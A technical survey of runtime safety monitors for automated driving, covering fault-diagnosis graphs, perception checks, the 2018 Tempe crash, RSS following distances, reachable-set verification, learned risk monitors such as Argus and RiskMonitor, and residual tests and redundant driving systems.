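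| Assumption about the tests | Faults identifiable with certainty |
|---|---|
| A test fails whenever anything it covers is wrong | 5 |
| A test may pass if everything it covers is wrong | 3 |
| A test may pass if anything it covers is wrong | 0 |

They describe the weakest kind of test as the easiest to implement, and their deterministic algorithm assumes tests of this kind. The algorithm looks for the smallest set of faults that would explain the failed tests, but it doesn't guarantee that this set is correct.

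Their alternative is to work with probabilities. Each test has a probability $p_{d,i}$ of detecting fault $i$ and a probability $p_{a,i}$ of a false alarm for it. If $f_i$ is 1 when fault $i$ is present and 0 when it is absent, the probability that the test passes is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \prod_i (1 - p_{d,i})^{f_i} \, (1 - p_{a,i})^{1 - f_i}.$$

Suppose a test compares camera and radar, with a detection probability of 0.9 and a false alarm probability of 0.02 for each sensor. It passes with a probability of 96% if both work, about 10% if one has missed an object, and 1% if both have. The 1% figure is reasonable when the two sensors make unrelated errors. But if both have missed the same pedestrian, their object lists agree and the test passes. Under the formula, a pass therefore counts as strong evidence against a shared miss, even though the comparison cannot detect one.

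Antonante and colleagues trained this version on data from ten simulated scenarios and compared it with two simple rules. One rule declares everything involved in a failed test faulty. The other uses a fixed order of reliability (radar, fusion, lidar, camera) and declares only the less reliable side faulty.

| Method | Accuracy in identifying the faults | Accuracy in detecting that something is wrong |
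|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic graph | 93.3% | 76.7% |
| Fixed order of reliability | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Everything in a failed test | 84.8% | 89.1% |

The probabilistic graph identifies faults only slightly more accurately than the fixed order. The test set contained 165 moments with 16 possible faults each, so the difference is 24 of 2,640 decisions. Accuracy also overstates performance when most of the possible faults are absent most of the time. Antonante and colleagues report that the graph detected 67% of the faults, with a precision of 85%. They recommend a simpler rule for deciding whether to raise an alarm, because the graph sometimes treats a failed test as a false alarm.

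In another scenario, a deer crossed the road. The camera and lidar missed it but the radar detected it, and the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.4 m/s and needed about 1.4 seconds to stop. The deer then left the radar's field of view, and for a few metres only the camera and lidar covered it. Both missed it, so the alarm stopped until the radar detected the deer again. A fallback that cancelled braking as soon as the tests passed would have released the brakes with the deer still in the road. Antonante and colleagues suggest making the test account for how unlikely an object is to vanish just because it leaves a sensor's view.

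### Own faults and inherited faults

A module can produce a wrong output because its input was wrong, even if the module is not at fault. In another experiment, Antonante and colleagues corrupted the car's GPS readings for 0.1 to 0.4 seconds at a time. PerSyS detected the problem in every test. It never identified the faulty modules using outputs from a single moment, but did so in 46% of cases using outputs from two successive moments. The GPS error had passed into the fused estimate of the car's position, so two modules were wrong in a graph that could identify only one. The labels in the 2022 experiments have a related weakness because they count a module as faulty whenever its output is wrong, even if it processed a bad input correctly.

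To separate the two cases, engineers can define an error for each module relative to the input it received:

| Module | Compare its output with |
|---|---|
| Perception | The objects actually present |
| Prediction | The paths that the listed objects later took |
| Planning | The listed objects and their predicted paths |
| Control | The planned trajectory |

In the first section's example, the planner's trajectory is unsafe only because perception missed a pedestrian at dusk. The trajectory stays clear of every object on the list that perception provided. If the pedestrian were on the list and the trajectory still passed 20 centimetres from her, the planner would have a fault of its own. Developers can check for this afterwards by adding the missing pedestrian to the recorded list and rerunning the planner. If it now brakes, it was working properly. This check is impossible during the drive,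 because no one yet knows what is missing from the list.

A detector can also fail because of a fault upstream, such as a frozen camera connection. *Fault Diagnosis for the Perception Software in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Hu, 2020) presents a method developed at General Motors that looks for such causes first. It measures how long the detector takes, which reveals timing faults. Then it checks whether the data is blank (no variation across the image) or frozen (no change since the last frame). It compares the detections with a list of reference objects only if the data passes both checks.

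The reference objects come from a world model, a digital description of the surroundings that could combine a detailed map, earlier recordings and reports from other vehicles. For each reference object, the program finds the detection that matches it best and scores the match by multiplying the overlap of their boxes by the similarity of their classes. The false negative rate is the average amount by which these scores fall short of 1, the score for a perfect match. In one frame, the camera's view contained five reference objects, and the detector found only one of them, a car, with an overlap of about 0.73. The rate was (4 + 0.27) / 5, or about 0.85.

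Hu tested the method on 50 frames with a hand-labelled world model and artificially added the blank, frozen and delayed data. The method distinguished the four types of fault in the examples shown. But it treats the world model as the truth, and the test doesn't show whether a moving car could obtain one of that quality. In one frame, the detector reported a potted plant that the world model did not contain, and the program counted this as a false detection. It would have done the same if the plant had been real and the world model incomplete.

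Leilani Gilpin's doctoral thesis *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations* (2020) proposes an architecture that relies on rules instead of a complete reference. Local checks test whether each subsystem's output is reasonable and record reasons that an engineer can inspect. A top-level explainer reconciles the results when they conflict. For example, a local check could reject the label "street lamp" for an object that is moving across the road, and the explainer could weigh this against the camera's high confidence. Local rules can work on an unmapped road, but they catch only the contradictions that someone has written a rule for. Hu's comparison can find a missing object that violates no rule, as long as the world model contains it.

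### The Tempe crash

The Uber test vehicle that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed how the software classified her as she pushed her bicycle across the road at night.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
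| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It predicted that an object classified as "other" would stay where it was and that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane, but the pedestrian was moving and was not following the lane.

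A test that only counted objects would have passed, because both the radar and the lidar had detected something, but a test of whether the classification stayed consistent over time would have failed. Antonante and colleagues cite a rule of this kind, under which an object classified as a cyclist with a probability above 0.7 should remain a cyclist with a probability above 0.6 for the next five frames. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever an object changed class three times within two seconds would have done so at least 2.7 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 50 metres away. At 45 mph (72 km/h), the car could have stopped in about 29 metres with the hardest braking the software allowed. The crash data can't be used to estimate how many needless alarms such a rule would raise in ordinary traffic.

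Uber was already concerned about false alarms. When its software detected an emergency, it held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. This delay began 1.2 seconds before the impact. The operator was looking down, and no alert sounded until the delay had ended.

Perception misclassified the pedestrian, but that error only partly explains the faulty path predictions. The object's successive positions showed it moving across the road, and the prediction software discarded them by design, so prediction was also at fault given the information it had. The planner's problem came mostly from the predictions, since none of the predicted paths crossed the car's until the last 1.5 seconds.

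The crash also shows how a plausible rule can be harmful. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software's design did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. A consistency test based on the same assumption, that pedestrians stay on pavements, would have flagged a correct classification of the woman as an error.

The Volvo also had its own forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could have provided a second check. Both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo told the NTSB that Volvo's systems were incompatible with Uber's. Their radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misinterpret each other's signals, and the brake module could not prioritise between two sets of braking commands.

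After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency, agreed with Volvo on which system's braking command takes priority, and left Volvo's warning and braking functions on during automated driving. It also removed the one-second delay and changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed. Uber then ran the recorded sensor data through the new software and reported that the software classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began to brake more than 4 seconds before it. The simulation included other software changes, so it does not show how much any single change contributed.

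## Monitoring prediction and planning

In Tempe, the planner relied on predicted paths in which the woman stayed out of the car's way until it was too late to stop. Monitors of prediction and planning are meant to catch errors in the forecast of what other road users will do or in the trajectory the car is about to drive. They are either rule-based or learned. A rule-based monitor applies explicit formulas to a proposed trajectory and can reject it before the car drives it. A learned monitor is trained on earlier forecasts or plans that went wrong, and estimates the risk that a new one will too.

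Rule-based checks are attractive because many planners now rely on heuristics or machine learning, which makes them powerful but hard to verify. Moller, Neher and colleagues (2025) therefore propose a supervisor for such planners. If a short formula checks every trajectory, engineers can verify the formula instead of the planner.

### A safe following distance

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), from the driver-assistance and self-driving technology company Mobileye, sets out such formulas under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). A car surrounded by traffic on a motorway cannot prevent others from hitting it, so RSS only aims to ensure that the car never causes an accident. It formalises five rules: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on the right of way, be careful where visibility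 is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

For the first rule, the worst case is that the car in front suddenly brakes hard while the car behind is still accelerating. The smallest safe gap between them is

$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r \rho + \frac{1}{2} a_{\text{max,accel}} \, \rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho \, a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2 a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2 a_{\text{max,brake}}} \right]_+$$

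where

- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and the front car;
- $\rho$ is the rear car's response time;
- $a_{\text{max,accel}}$ is the most the rear car accelerates during that time;
- $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ is the least it brakes afterwards;
- $a_{\text{max,brake}}$ is the hardest the front car brakes;
- $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ replaces a negative result with zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, and the three accelerations are 2, 4 and 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car covers 10.25 metres and speeds up to 21 m/s. It then stops in 21² / 8, or about 55.1 metres. The front car stops in 20² / 16 = 25 metres. The safe gap is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres, which is about two seconds of travel at 20 m/s. A plan that reduces the gap to 30 metres at the same speed fails the check.

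When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must brake at a rate of at least $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ once the response time is over, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this never hits the one in front, as long as the front car does not reverse or brake harder than $a_{\text{max,brake}}$.

The rear car cannot determine how hard the front car can brake. If the front car in the example can brake at 10 m/s², the safe gap is 45.4 metres, and a rear car that keeps 40.4 metres could crash. Assuming the front car can stop instantly would remove this risk but increase the gap to 65.4 metres, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that normal traffic could not flow under that assumption. They want regulators to set the assumed values.

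*REDriver* (2024) checks Apollo's plans against formalised traffic laws. It computes a robustness value that gets smaller as a plan comes closer to breaking a law. One experiment used traffic-light junctions chosen because Apollo reliably broke the law there. Apollo sometimes stopped before a junction although it had enough room to pass safely, which a check for collisions alone would not have flagged. REDriver made it drive on.

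### Road users missing from the object list

The formula for the safe gap needs the distance to the car in front. If perception reports 45 metres when the true distance is 38, the plan passes. The plan also passes if perception misses the car altogether, because there is no gap to check. The main weakness of plan checks is that a check that relies on perception's object list cannot react to anything perception has missed, such as the pedestrian in the first section.

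One reply is to treat perception as a separate problem. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues guarantee only the planning, and want at least two independent subsystems to be able to detect every object. The safety of the whole car then depends on how independent those subsystems really are.

*Perception Simplex* (2022) takes another approach, which aims to protect the car directly from faults in obstacle detection. In a Simplex architecture, a simple, verified controller takes over from a more capable one when safety is at risk. This helps against a missed obstacle only if something other than the faulty detector notices the obstacle.

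A planner can also allow for road users it cannot see. The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an obstructed view as a reason to shrink the set of states that count as safe. Suppose a parked van 12 metres ahead hides part of the kerb. With a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 4 m/s², the car can stop before the van only if it is travelling at 8 m/s (29 km/h) or less, so a safety check would reject any faster plan. This works only where the car has detected that its view is blocked, so it does not protect a pedestrian in plain view whom the detector has missed.

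### Online verification with reachable sets

A following distance is enough for a single lane, but at a junction other road users can move in many directions. Online verification handles this by computing reachable sets, which contain every position a road user could occupy at a given moment without exceeding stated limits. If a pedestrian can move at up to 2 m/s in any direction, her reachable set is a circle with a radius of 2 metres after one second and 6 metres after three. The verifier computes these sets for every listed road user at each step of the plan. If the car's planned position never overlaps any of them, no behaviour within the limits can lead to a collision.

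Pek and colleagues (2020) combine such verification with a fallback. Their method verifies the intended trajectory while the car is driving and, if that trajectory is unsafe, executes a fail-safe one that brings the car to a standstill (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*). A car can always have such a stop ready if it enters each new stretch of road only after verifying a safe stop from the end of that stretch. If the next plan fails verification, the car carries out the stop it has already verified.

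The guarantee depends on three assumptions. Every relevant road user must be on the object list, with roughly the right position and speed. They must all stay within the limits, and a pedestrian who breaks into a run at 5 m/s exceeds them. The car must also be able to follow the verified trajectory, which it may not be able to do on ice.

Xiong and colleagues object that verification relies on accurate predictions, which many learned planners do not guarantee. Reachable sets require less accuracy, because a set only has to contain the path a road user eventually takes. But large sets make driving impractical. A circle with a radius of 6 metres around someone on the pavement covers the whole nearest lane, so the car could rarely pass. Engineers can shrink the sets by assuming that people obey traffic rules, but the guarantee then fails when they don't, as in the Tempe crash.

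*Safety Evaluation of Motion Plans Using Trajectory Predictors as Forward Reachable Set Estimators* describes how to learn the sets from data instead. A trajectory predictor estimates each road user's likely future positions, and the monitor turns them into sets. It then calibrates the sets by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses recorded cases to adjust them until they contain the true path with a chosen probability. Because this calibration may not hold in unfamiliar traffic, a filter makes the sets more conservative when the predictor has recently performed badly. This makes safety highly probable, whereas sets based on fixed physical limits would guarantee it as long as those limits hold.

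### Argus and end-to-end driving

Rule-based checks also work on end-to-end driving systems, which combine perception, prediction and planning in a single trained model. *ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that uses the system's planned trajectory and an overhead map of the surroundings, which a neural network produces from the car's cameras. The monitor extends the current motion of every road user three seconds ahead and checks for overlap with the car's planned positions. To allow for errors in this simple forecast, it gradually enlarges the outlines of other vehicles to up to twice their size. It also checks for missed stop signs and red lights, and for a car that has stopped for no valid reason. If a predicted collision or a missed stop signal appears in more than a set number of recent checks, a simpler driving program takes over.

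Wang, Lu and colleagues tested Argus with three end-to-end systems in the CARLA simulator, on 220 short routes designed to be hazardous. They also ran Argus with the simulator's exact data about the surroundings in place of the camera-based map.

| Driving system | Collisions per km, alone | With Argus | With Argus and exact data |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 8.23 | 4.31 | 4.19 |
| UniAD | 10.66 | 4.90 | 3.90 |
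| VAD | 10.67 | 5.16 | 4.14 |

Argus roughly halved collisions. The share of routes completed without a violation rose from 14–17% to 33–40%. On 20 longer and more complex routes, no system completed any route successfully, with or without Argus.

Replacing Argus's camera-based map with exact data reduced collisions slightly further, so perception errors explain only a small part of the remaining collisions. Perception errors mattered more for stop-signal violations. Argus prevented about half of these with the camera-based map and all of them with exact data.

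The runs with exact data also show that a formal guarantee can be narrow. Wang, Lu and colleagues argue that Argus keeps the car safe if perception and dynamics are accurate, but about four collisions per kilometre remained in these runs. Their proof for the simpler driving program covers only rear-end collisions with road users ahead, and the three-second forecast cannot predict a driver's sudden swerve.

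They also report an F₃ score of 0.899 for the decision to take over. This score combines the detection rate and precision but weights the detection rate much more heavily. A monitor that caught every violation would reach 0.899 even if 53% of its takeovers were unnecessary, so the score is a poor measure of how often Argus takes over unnecessarily.

### Forecasts that are unfamiliar, wrong or harmful

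Learned monitors can assess a forecast before the planner uses it. Wiederer and colleagues (2023) built two monitors on one trajectory predictor. The predictor's encoder turns each traffic scene into a list of numbers, which both monitors use. One is a density model, which represents the scenes in the training data as overlapping clusters. A scene far from every cluster has a low density and counts as novel. The other is a supervised head, a small network trained to estimate how far the forecast will be from the road user's actual path.

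*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) reports that the density model finds novel scenes, but the supervised head is better at predicting error. As with object detection, a familiar scene can still be difficult. At an ordinary crossroads, a predictor trained on thousands of cars like the one approaching may still be unable to predict whether it will turn.

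Farid and colleagues (2023) argue that a forecast error, however large, should raise an alarm only if it affects the car's plan. Suppose the predictor expects two cyclists to continue along the edge of the road. One turns into a side street and ends up 6 metres from her forecast position, which makes no difference to the car. The other moves 1 metre to the left, into the car's path. A monitor trained on distance alone would rate the first error as six times worse than the second.

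Judging errors by their effect on the plan solves this problem but makes the failure labels depend on the planner. An error that is harmless while the car stays in its lane may be dangerous if the planner decides to change lanes, so a new planner can require new labels.

### RiskMonitor

Xiong and colleagues apply this idea to the plan itself. Their tool, RiskMonitor, predicts whether a planned trajectory will bring the car within 1 metre of another road user in the next three seconds. For training, they compared each plan with the true positions of all road users in recorded drives, including those the planner had not detected. They called every approach this close a collision, although many would not involve contact.

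One version of RiskMonitor uses only the planner's tokens, the internal values it converts into its own trajectory and its forecasts of others' paths. The second version also uses geometry, mainly the distances between the planned trajectory and each forecast path. Xiong and colleagues compared both with a rule-based check for overlap between the plan and the planner's most likely forecasts. They tested four end-to-end planners on nuScenes, a dataset of recorded city driving, where 7% to 8% of the plans led to a collision in this broad sense.

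| Planner | AUROC, rule-based check | AUROC, tokens only | AUROC, tokens and geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| VAD | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| GenAD | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| SparseDrive | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

The rule-based check was often right when it found an overlap, but it found one in only 45% to 61% of the collisions. It scored all the remaining plans zero, while the version of RiskMonitor with geometry could still rank them by risk. In an experiment on UniAD, geometry accounted for most of that version's advantage over the one with tokens alone. Advani and colleagues likewise found that internal values added no clear benefit once a monitor had the car's own state and planned trajectory.

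An AUROC of 0.9 is still far from sufficient for a usable alarm. With one false alarm every two minutes, RiskMonitor with geometry detected between 34% and 54% of the dangerous episodes, depending on the planner. With one every 30 seconds, it detected 71% to 84%. Xiong and colleagues say that their test data, which contains 50 minutes of driving, is too short to measure rates suitable for real vehicles, such as one false alarm per hour.

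In their results, 10.6% to 20.7% of the collisions, depending on the planner, involved an object that the planner had not detected. RiskMonitor can sometimes detect these collisions because its training labels include undetected objects, so it can learn which internal values tend to accompany a miss. However, at a false alarm rate of 10%, the tokens-only version detected a smaller share of these collisions than of the others on all four planners. On UniAD, which passes only tracked road users to its planner, both versions detected few of the collisions with undetected objects.

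Xiong and colleagues then let the monitors trigger the brakes in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that generates realistic camera images of dangerous situations. The car driven by UniAD braked to a standstill at the first alarm.

| Other road user | Collision rate, UniAD alone | With rule-based check | With RiskMonitor, tokens only | With RiskMonitor, tokens and geometry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 36.6% | 1.4% | 6.0% | 0.6% |
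| Approaching head-on | 85.2% | 81.6% | 43.6% | 55.6% |
| Approaching from the side | 70.0% | 16.8% | 30.0% | 14.8% |
| Average | 63.9% | 33.3% | 26.5% | 23.7% |

Against stationary and crossing road users, the rule-based check was nearly as good as RiskMonitor with geometry, but it hardly helped against oncoming ones. The tokens-only version performed best against oncoming road users, so adding geometry does not always help. All the situations were dangerous by design, so the test did not penalise needless stops.

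### REDOUBT

RiskMonitor produces one risk score, whereas *REDOUBT* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) assesses the novelty of the scene and the uncertainty of the decision separately. REDOUBT uses a planner's internal representation of the scene, the candidate trajectories and the probability the planner gives each one. It measures novelty with a generative model that estimates how likely the scene would be in the training data. A second network predicts whether the chosen trajectory will cause a collision, whether it will leave the road, and how far it will depart from what a human driver did.

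Collisions and road departures are rare in recorded driving, so Wang, Zhou and colleagues replaced accident labels with a geometric penalty. They cover the car's outline with circles of radius $R_c$ and measure the distance $d$ from each circle's centre to the nearest obstacle. When $d$ is smaller than $R_c$, the collision penalty is

$$e^{R_c - d} - 1.$$

With a radius of 1 metre, an obstacle 0.9 metres from the centre adds a penalty of about 0.11, and one at 0.5 metres adds about 0.65. The trajectory's score is its average penalty, and a score above a threshold counts as a violation. The network can therefore learn from near misses as well as crashes.

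REDOUBT accepts a plan only if the scene is familiar and the decision is certain. It therefore rejects confident decisions in unfamiliar scenes, which an uncertainty check alone would accept, and uncertain decisions in familiar scenes, which a novelty check alone would accept. But using both checks also raises the false alarm rate. If each check wrongly rejected 10% of sound plans and their errors were independent, the two together would reject 19%.

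Wang, Zhou and colleagues report that both parts of REDOUBT outperform earlier methods on nuPlan, a dataset for testing planners. Xiong and colleagues point out that REDOUBT assumes correct information about objects and lanes, so these tests don't show how it would perform after a perception error.

### Commands that make a mission impossible

A plan can avoid collisions and still be wrong. Suppose a delivery vehicle has to stop at a depot before its destination. Staying in the left lane past the depot's exit is safe, but if the vehicle doesn't have enough fuel to turn back, it can no longer complete the delivery.

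Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, built a monitor that simulates the effects of each command several steps ahead before the vehicle carries it out. The monitor rejects the command if any predicted state is unsafe or makes it impossible to complete the rest of the mission, which consists of required checkpoints, a goal, restricted areas and a fuel budget. After a rejection, a fallback controller slows the vehicle and keeps it in its lane.

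Tsai and Hariri tested the monitor by introducing faulty commands in highway-env, a simple traffic simulator. The faults made the vehicle skip or delay a checkpoint, approach or enter a restricted area, or use too much of its budget. They triggered the faults where they would do the most harm, such as just before a checkpoint. Some faults lasted for the rest of the run, and others partly cleared up. Tsai and Hariri ran each method 108 times with varying traffic and three arrangements of checkpoints.

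| Method | Missions completed | Rate of detecting infeasible missions | Fallback activations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 44% | 0% | 0 |
| Simplex safety monitor | 44% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Check of the current mission state | 44% | 41% | 30.3 |
| Check of predicted mission states | 73% | 59% | 5.4 |

The Simplex monitor scored zero because it has no information about checkpoints or fuel. The mission check that used only the current state detected many of the problems but did not increase the number of completed missions compared with having no monitor, because it often reacted too late. Prediction also had to reach far enough ahead. The success rate was 52% when the monitor looked one step ahead, 72% with four steps and 73% with eight.

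In a smaller test of 36 runs per method, Tsai and Hariri used a learned driving policy to generate the commands. The monitor raised the policy's success rate from 28% to 75%, so the benefit does not depend on one planner.

Tsai and Hariri also examined 30 runs that failed despite the monitor. The fallback activated in all of them but could not save the mission, often because traffic was dense. In nine runs, the monitor detected the mission fault late or not at all. Tsai and Hariri conclude that better recovery and replanning are now more important than better detection.

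That conclusion applies to the three kinds of fault the monitor was designed to detect. Tsai and Hariri did not inject perception errors, which could make the monitor misjudge where the vehicle is or which lanes are free. Without injected faults, the monitor needlessly rejected 1% to 11% of feasible commands, depending on how far ahead it checked. This test looks small, because the reported success rates of 67%, 83% and 100% are what four, five and six successes out of six runs would give.

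## Monitoring control: residual tests and a second driving system

Even a safe plan fails if the car doesn't follow it, for example because of ice or a faulty steering motor. Engineers have long monitored control, the last stage of the pipeline, with residual tests. These tests need a model of how the vehicle responds to commands but no record of past failures.

### The residual test

At each step, the model predicts what a sensor should measure, given the latest command and the car's current state. The residual $r$ is the measured value $y$ minus the predicted value $\hat{y}$. It is rarely zero, because sensors are noisy and no model is exact, so the monitor compares it with its normal spread $\sigma$:

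$$q = \left( \frac{y - \hat{y}}{\sigma} \right)^2$$

If the residuals of a healthy car follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, then $q$ follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, and a threshold of 6.63 gives a false alarm in 1% of tests. To test several measurements together, the monitor computes $q = \mathbf{r}^{\top} S^{-1} \mathbf{r}$, where $\mathbf{r}$ lists the residuals and the matrix $S$ describes how they normally vary together. For the same false alarm rate, the threshold rises with the number of measurements and is 9.21 for two.

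Suppose a car with 2.8 metres between its axles takes a bend at 14 m/s, and the controller commands a front-wheel angle of 0.04 radians (2.3 degrees). If the tyres grip, the car should turn about its vertical axis at a yaw rate of about 14 × 0.04 / 2.8 = 0.20 rad/s. The gyroscope measures 0.29 rad/s, so the residual is 0.09 rad/s. With a standard deviation of 0.03 rad/s, $q = (0.09/0.03)^2 = 9$. This is above the threshold of 6.63, so the monitor raises an alarm.

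This alarm could mean that the rear tyres are sliding, the steering motor has turned the wheels too far, or the gyroscope is reading too high while the car turns as planned. An accelerometer can help distinguish these faults. In a steady turn, sideways acceleration equals speed times yaw rate, which is 2.8 m/s² at the planned 0.20 rad/s and 4.1 m/s² at the gyroscope's reading of 0.29 rad/s. If the accelerometer reads 2.8 m/s², the gyroscope is probably wrong. If it reads 4.1 m/s², the car is probably turning too sharply, and a sensor on the steering can show whether the motor caused this.

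At 100 tests per second, a false alarm rate of 1% means one false alarm every second on average. To reduce false alarms, designers can require several high values in a row or test an average over a longer period, but both delay the alarm.

Slow drift is harder to detect than a sudden fault. If a gyroscope drifts until it reads 0.03 rad/s too high, the residual shifts by only one standard deviation and about 94% of individual tests still pass. Yet a heading computed from that gyroscope alone would be wrong by 17 degrees after ten seconds. The test may miss the drift altogether if the model's prediction starts from an estimate that the same gyroscope keeps updating, because the error then appears in both the measured and predicted values and mostly cancels out.

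Averaging 100 residuals would expose a constant error of 0.03. If the noise in successive measurements is independent, the average has a standard deviation of 0.003, a tenth of the error. But averaging would expose errors in the vehicle model just as well. Suppose heavy luggage behind the rear axle makes a healthy car turn at 0.25 rad/s where the model predicts 0.20. The test would raise a false alarm 18% of the time even without averaging. Doubling $\sigma$ to 0.06 would remove nearly all of these alarms, but the reading of 0.29 would then also pass, with $q = 2.25$.

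A residual test also doesn't show whether the command was sensible. If perception misses the pedestrian at dusk, the residual stays near zero until the impact. To check the command, a monitor needs another source for what the command should have been.

### Arguing Machines

Fridman, Jenik and Reimer (2017), in *Arguing Machines*, used a second driving system as that source. Their primary system was the first generation of Tesla Autopilot, a production driver-assistance system that they treated as a black box. Their secondary system was a neural network that computes a steering angle directly from camera images. The monitor warns the driver if the two systems' steering angles differ too much.

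Fridman and colleagues had 420 hours of video, about 45 million frames, from 16 Teslas driving on Autopilot. The network learned to reproduce the steering angles recorded while Autopilot kept the car in its lane. They reasoned that, apart from lane changes and disengagements, Autopilot had stayed in the lane, so they could use its steering as the correct answer without human annotation. Most of the driving was straight, so they selected a balanced set of about 100,000 frames for training and 50,000 for validation. They tested five kinds of input, and the network was most accurate with one that combined three differences between earlier and later frames, covering the past second. Subtracting frames highlights whatever has moved in the image, such as lane markings.

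The network has a different design from Autopilot and was trained separately, but its independence is limited because it learned to steer from the system it monitors. If Autopilot regularly drifted towards the kerb on a certain kind of bend and drivers tolerated it, the network could learn to do the same.

The monitor compares the two systems in three steps:

1. It limits both steering angles to between −10 and +10 degrees and divides them by 10.
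2. It subtracts one from the other in each frame and adds up the differences over one second, or 30 frames.
3. It raises an alarm if the sum exceeds a threshold, which Fridman and colleagues set at 10.

A steady gap of 4 degrees adds up to 0.4 × 30 = 12 and triggers an alarm, while a steady gap of 3 degrees adds up to 9 and does not. The limit in the first step makes the monitor miss some large gaps. If one system steers 12 degrees to the left and the other steers 25 degrees to the left, both count as 10, so the measured difference is zero.

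Fridman and colleagues tested the monitor on 6,500 disengagements, some initiated by the driver and some by Autopilot. They compared one-second windows near these disengagements with windows from the rest of the driving. At the threshold of 10, the mean error rate was 0.096, which they describe as 90.4% accuracy in predicting a disengagement within the next five seconds.

The mean combines the rates of missed disengagements and false alarms, so it determines only their sum, 19.2%. If the two rates were equal, each would be 9.6%, and the detection rate would be 90.4%. A detection rate of 85% with a false alarm rate of 4.2% would give the same mean.

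Even with the equal split, the warning system would be tiresome. The 6,500 disengagements, at six seconds each, cover about 39,000 of the 1.5 million seconds of driving. If the monitor tested every second of driving, it would raise about 35,000 correct alarms and 141,000 false ones. Only one alarm in five would be correct, and the driver would get between five and six seconds of false alarms per minute.

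The failure labels also cover every takeover, whether the driver was leaving the motorway or avoiding a crash. The period around each disengagement includes the second after it, when a human may already be steering, so some of the detected disagreement may be between the network and the driver. The conclusion of the later version, *Arguing Machines* (2019), presents the 90.4% as the detection rate for disengagements that human annotators had labelled as challenging. However, its method section describes no such labelling and gives the same calculation as the 2017 version, so the 90.4% is better read as average accuracy over all disengagements.

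For a road demonstration, Fridman and colleagues installed the network in a Tesla Model S with its own dashboard camera and a small NVIDIA computer. The computer read the steering angle from the car's internal data network, and a 23-inch screen displayed the car's angle, the network's angle, and a warning when they disagreed. The delay from camera to screen was under 200 milliseconds. In evening rush-hour traffic, the system appeared to work reliably and warned the driver of several difficult situations in advance. The drive shows that the comparison can run in real time, but Fridman and colleagues did not count missed or false warnings.

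### Which system is wrong?

If Autopilot steers straight ahead and the network steers 5 degrees to the left, the difference doesn't show which is right. *Arguing Machines* leaves the decision to a driver who can see the road.

An experiment in the 2019 version suggests how hard the choice would be without one. Two image classifiers, ResNet as the primary system and VGG as the secondary, disagreed on 23.3% of 50,000 labelled photographs. Giving those images to a human who always answers correctly would reduce ResNet's error rate from 25.2% to 10.7%, compared with 19.3% if the human received the same number of images at random. Disagreement is therefore a good way to find difficult cases.

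Comparing the two networks' answers is a poor way to settle their disagreements. The published error rates imply that ResNet was right in about 38% of the disagreements, VGG in 21%, and neither in 41%, so always choosing the answer from ResNet, the more accurate network, would have been wrong most of the time. On another 10.7% of all images, both networks gave the same wrong answer, so comparing their answers could not have revealed the error.

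These proportions come from photographs, and may be different for two driving systems. But a driverless vehicle presents the same difficulty. Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Safety Shell* that neither system measures the truth directly, so when the two disagree, either or both could be wrong. Two identical systems would make the same mistake on the same input, so comparing them would not reveal it. The designs that Hanselaar and colleagues survey therefore combine systems that perceive the road or plan in different ways.

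Such systems also differ in many harmless ways; for example, one may place a parked car 20 centimetres further left than the other. Hanselaar and colleagues warn that a vehicle that stops whenever two perception systems disagree will stop far too often. They describe a design that plans only through space both systems consider free. If either system reports an obstacle, the car drives around it, so a false detection no longer triggers an emergency stop. This leaves the car less space to drive in, and a false detection across the whole lane still blocks it.

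### Choosing between complete channels

Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024), in *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*, address how to choose between complete driving channels. A channel contains everything from the sensors to the motion plan, and some vehicles already have several in case a computer or sensor breaks. For example, Mobileye uses one channel with only cameras and another with only radar and lidar. All channels share the same steering and brakes, so these still need a residual test.

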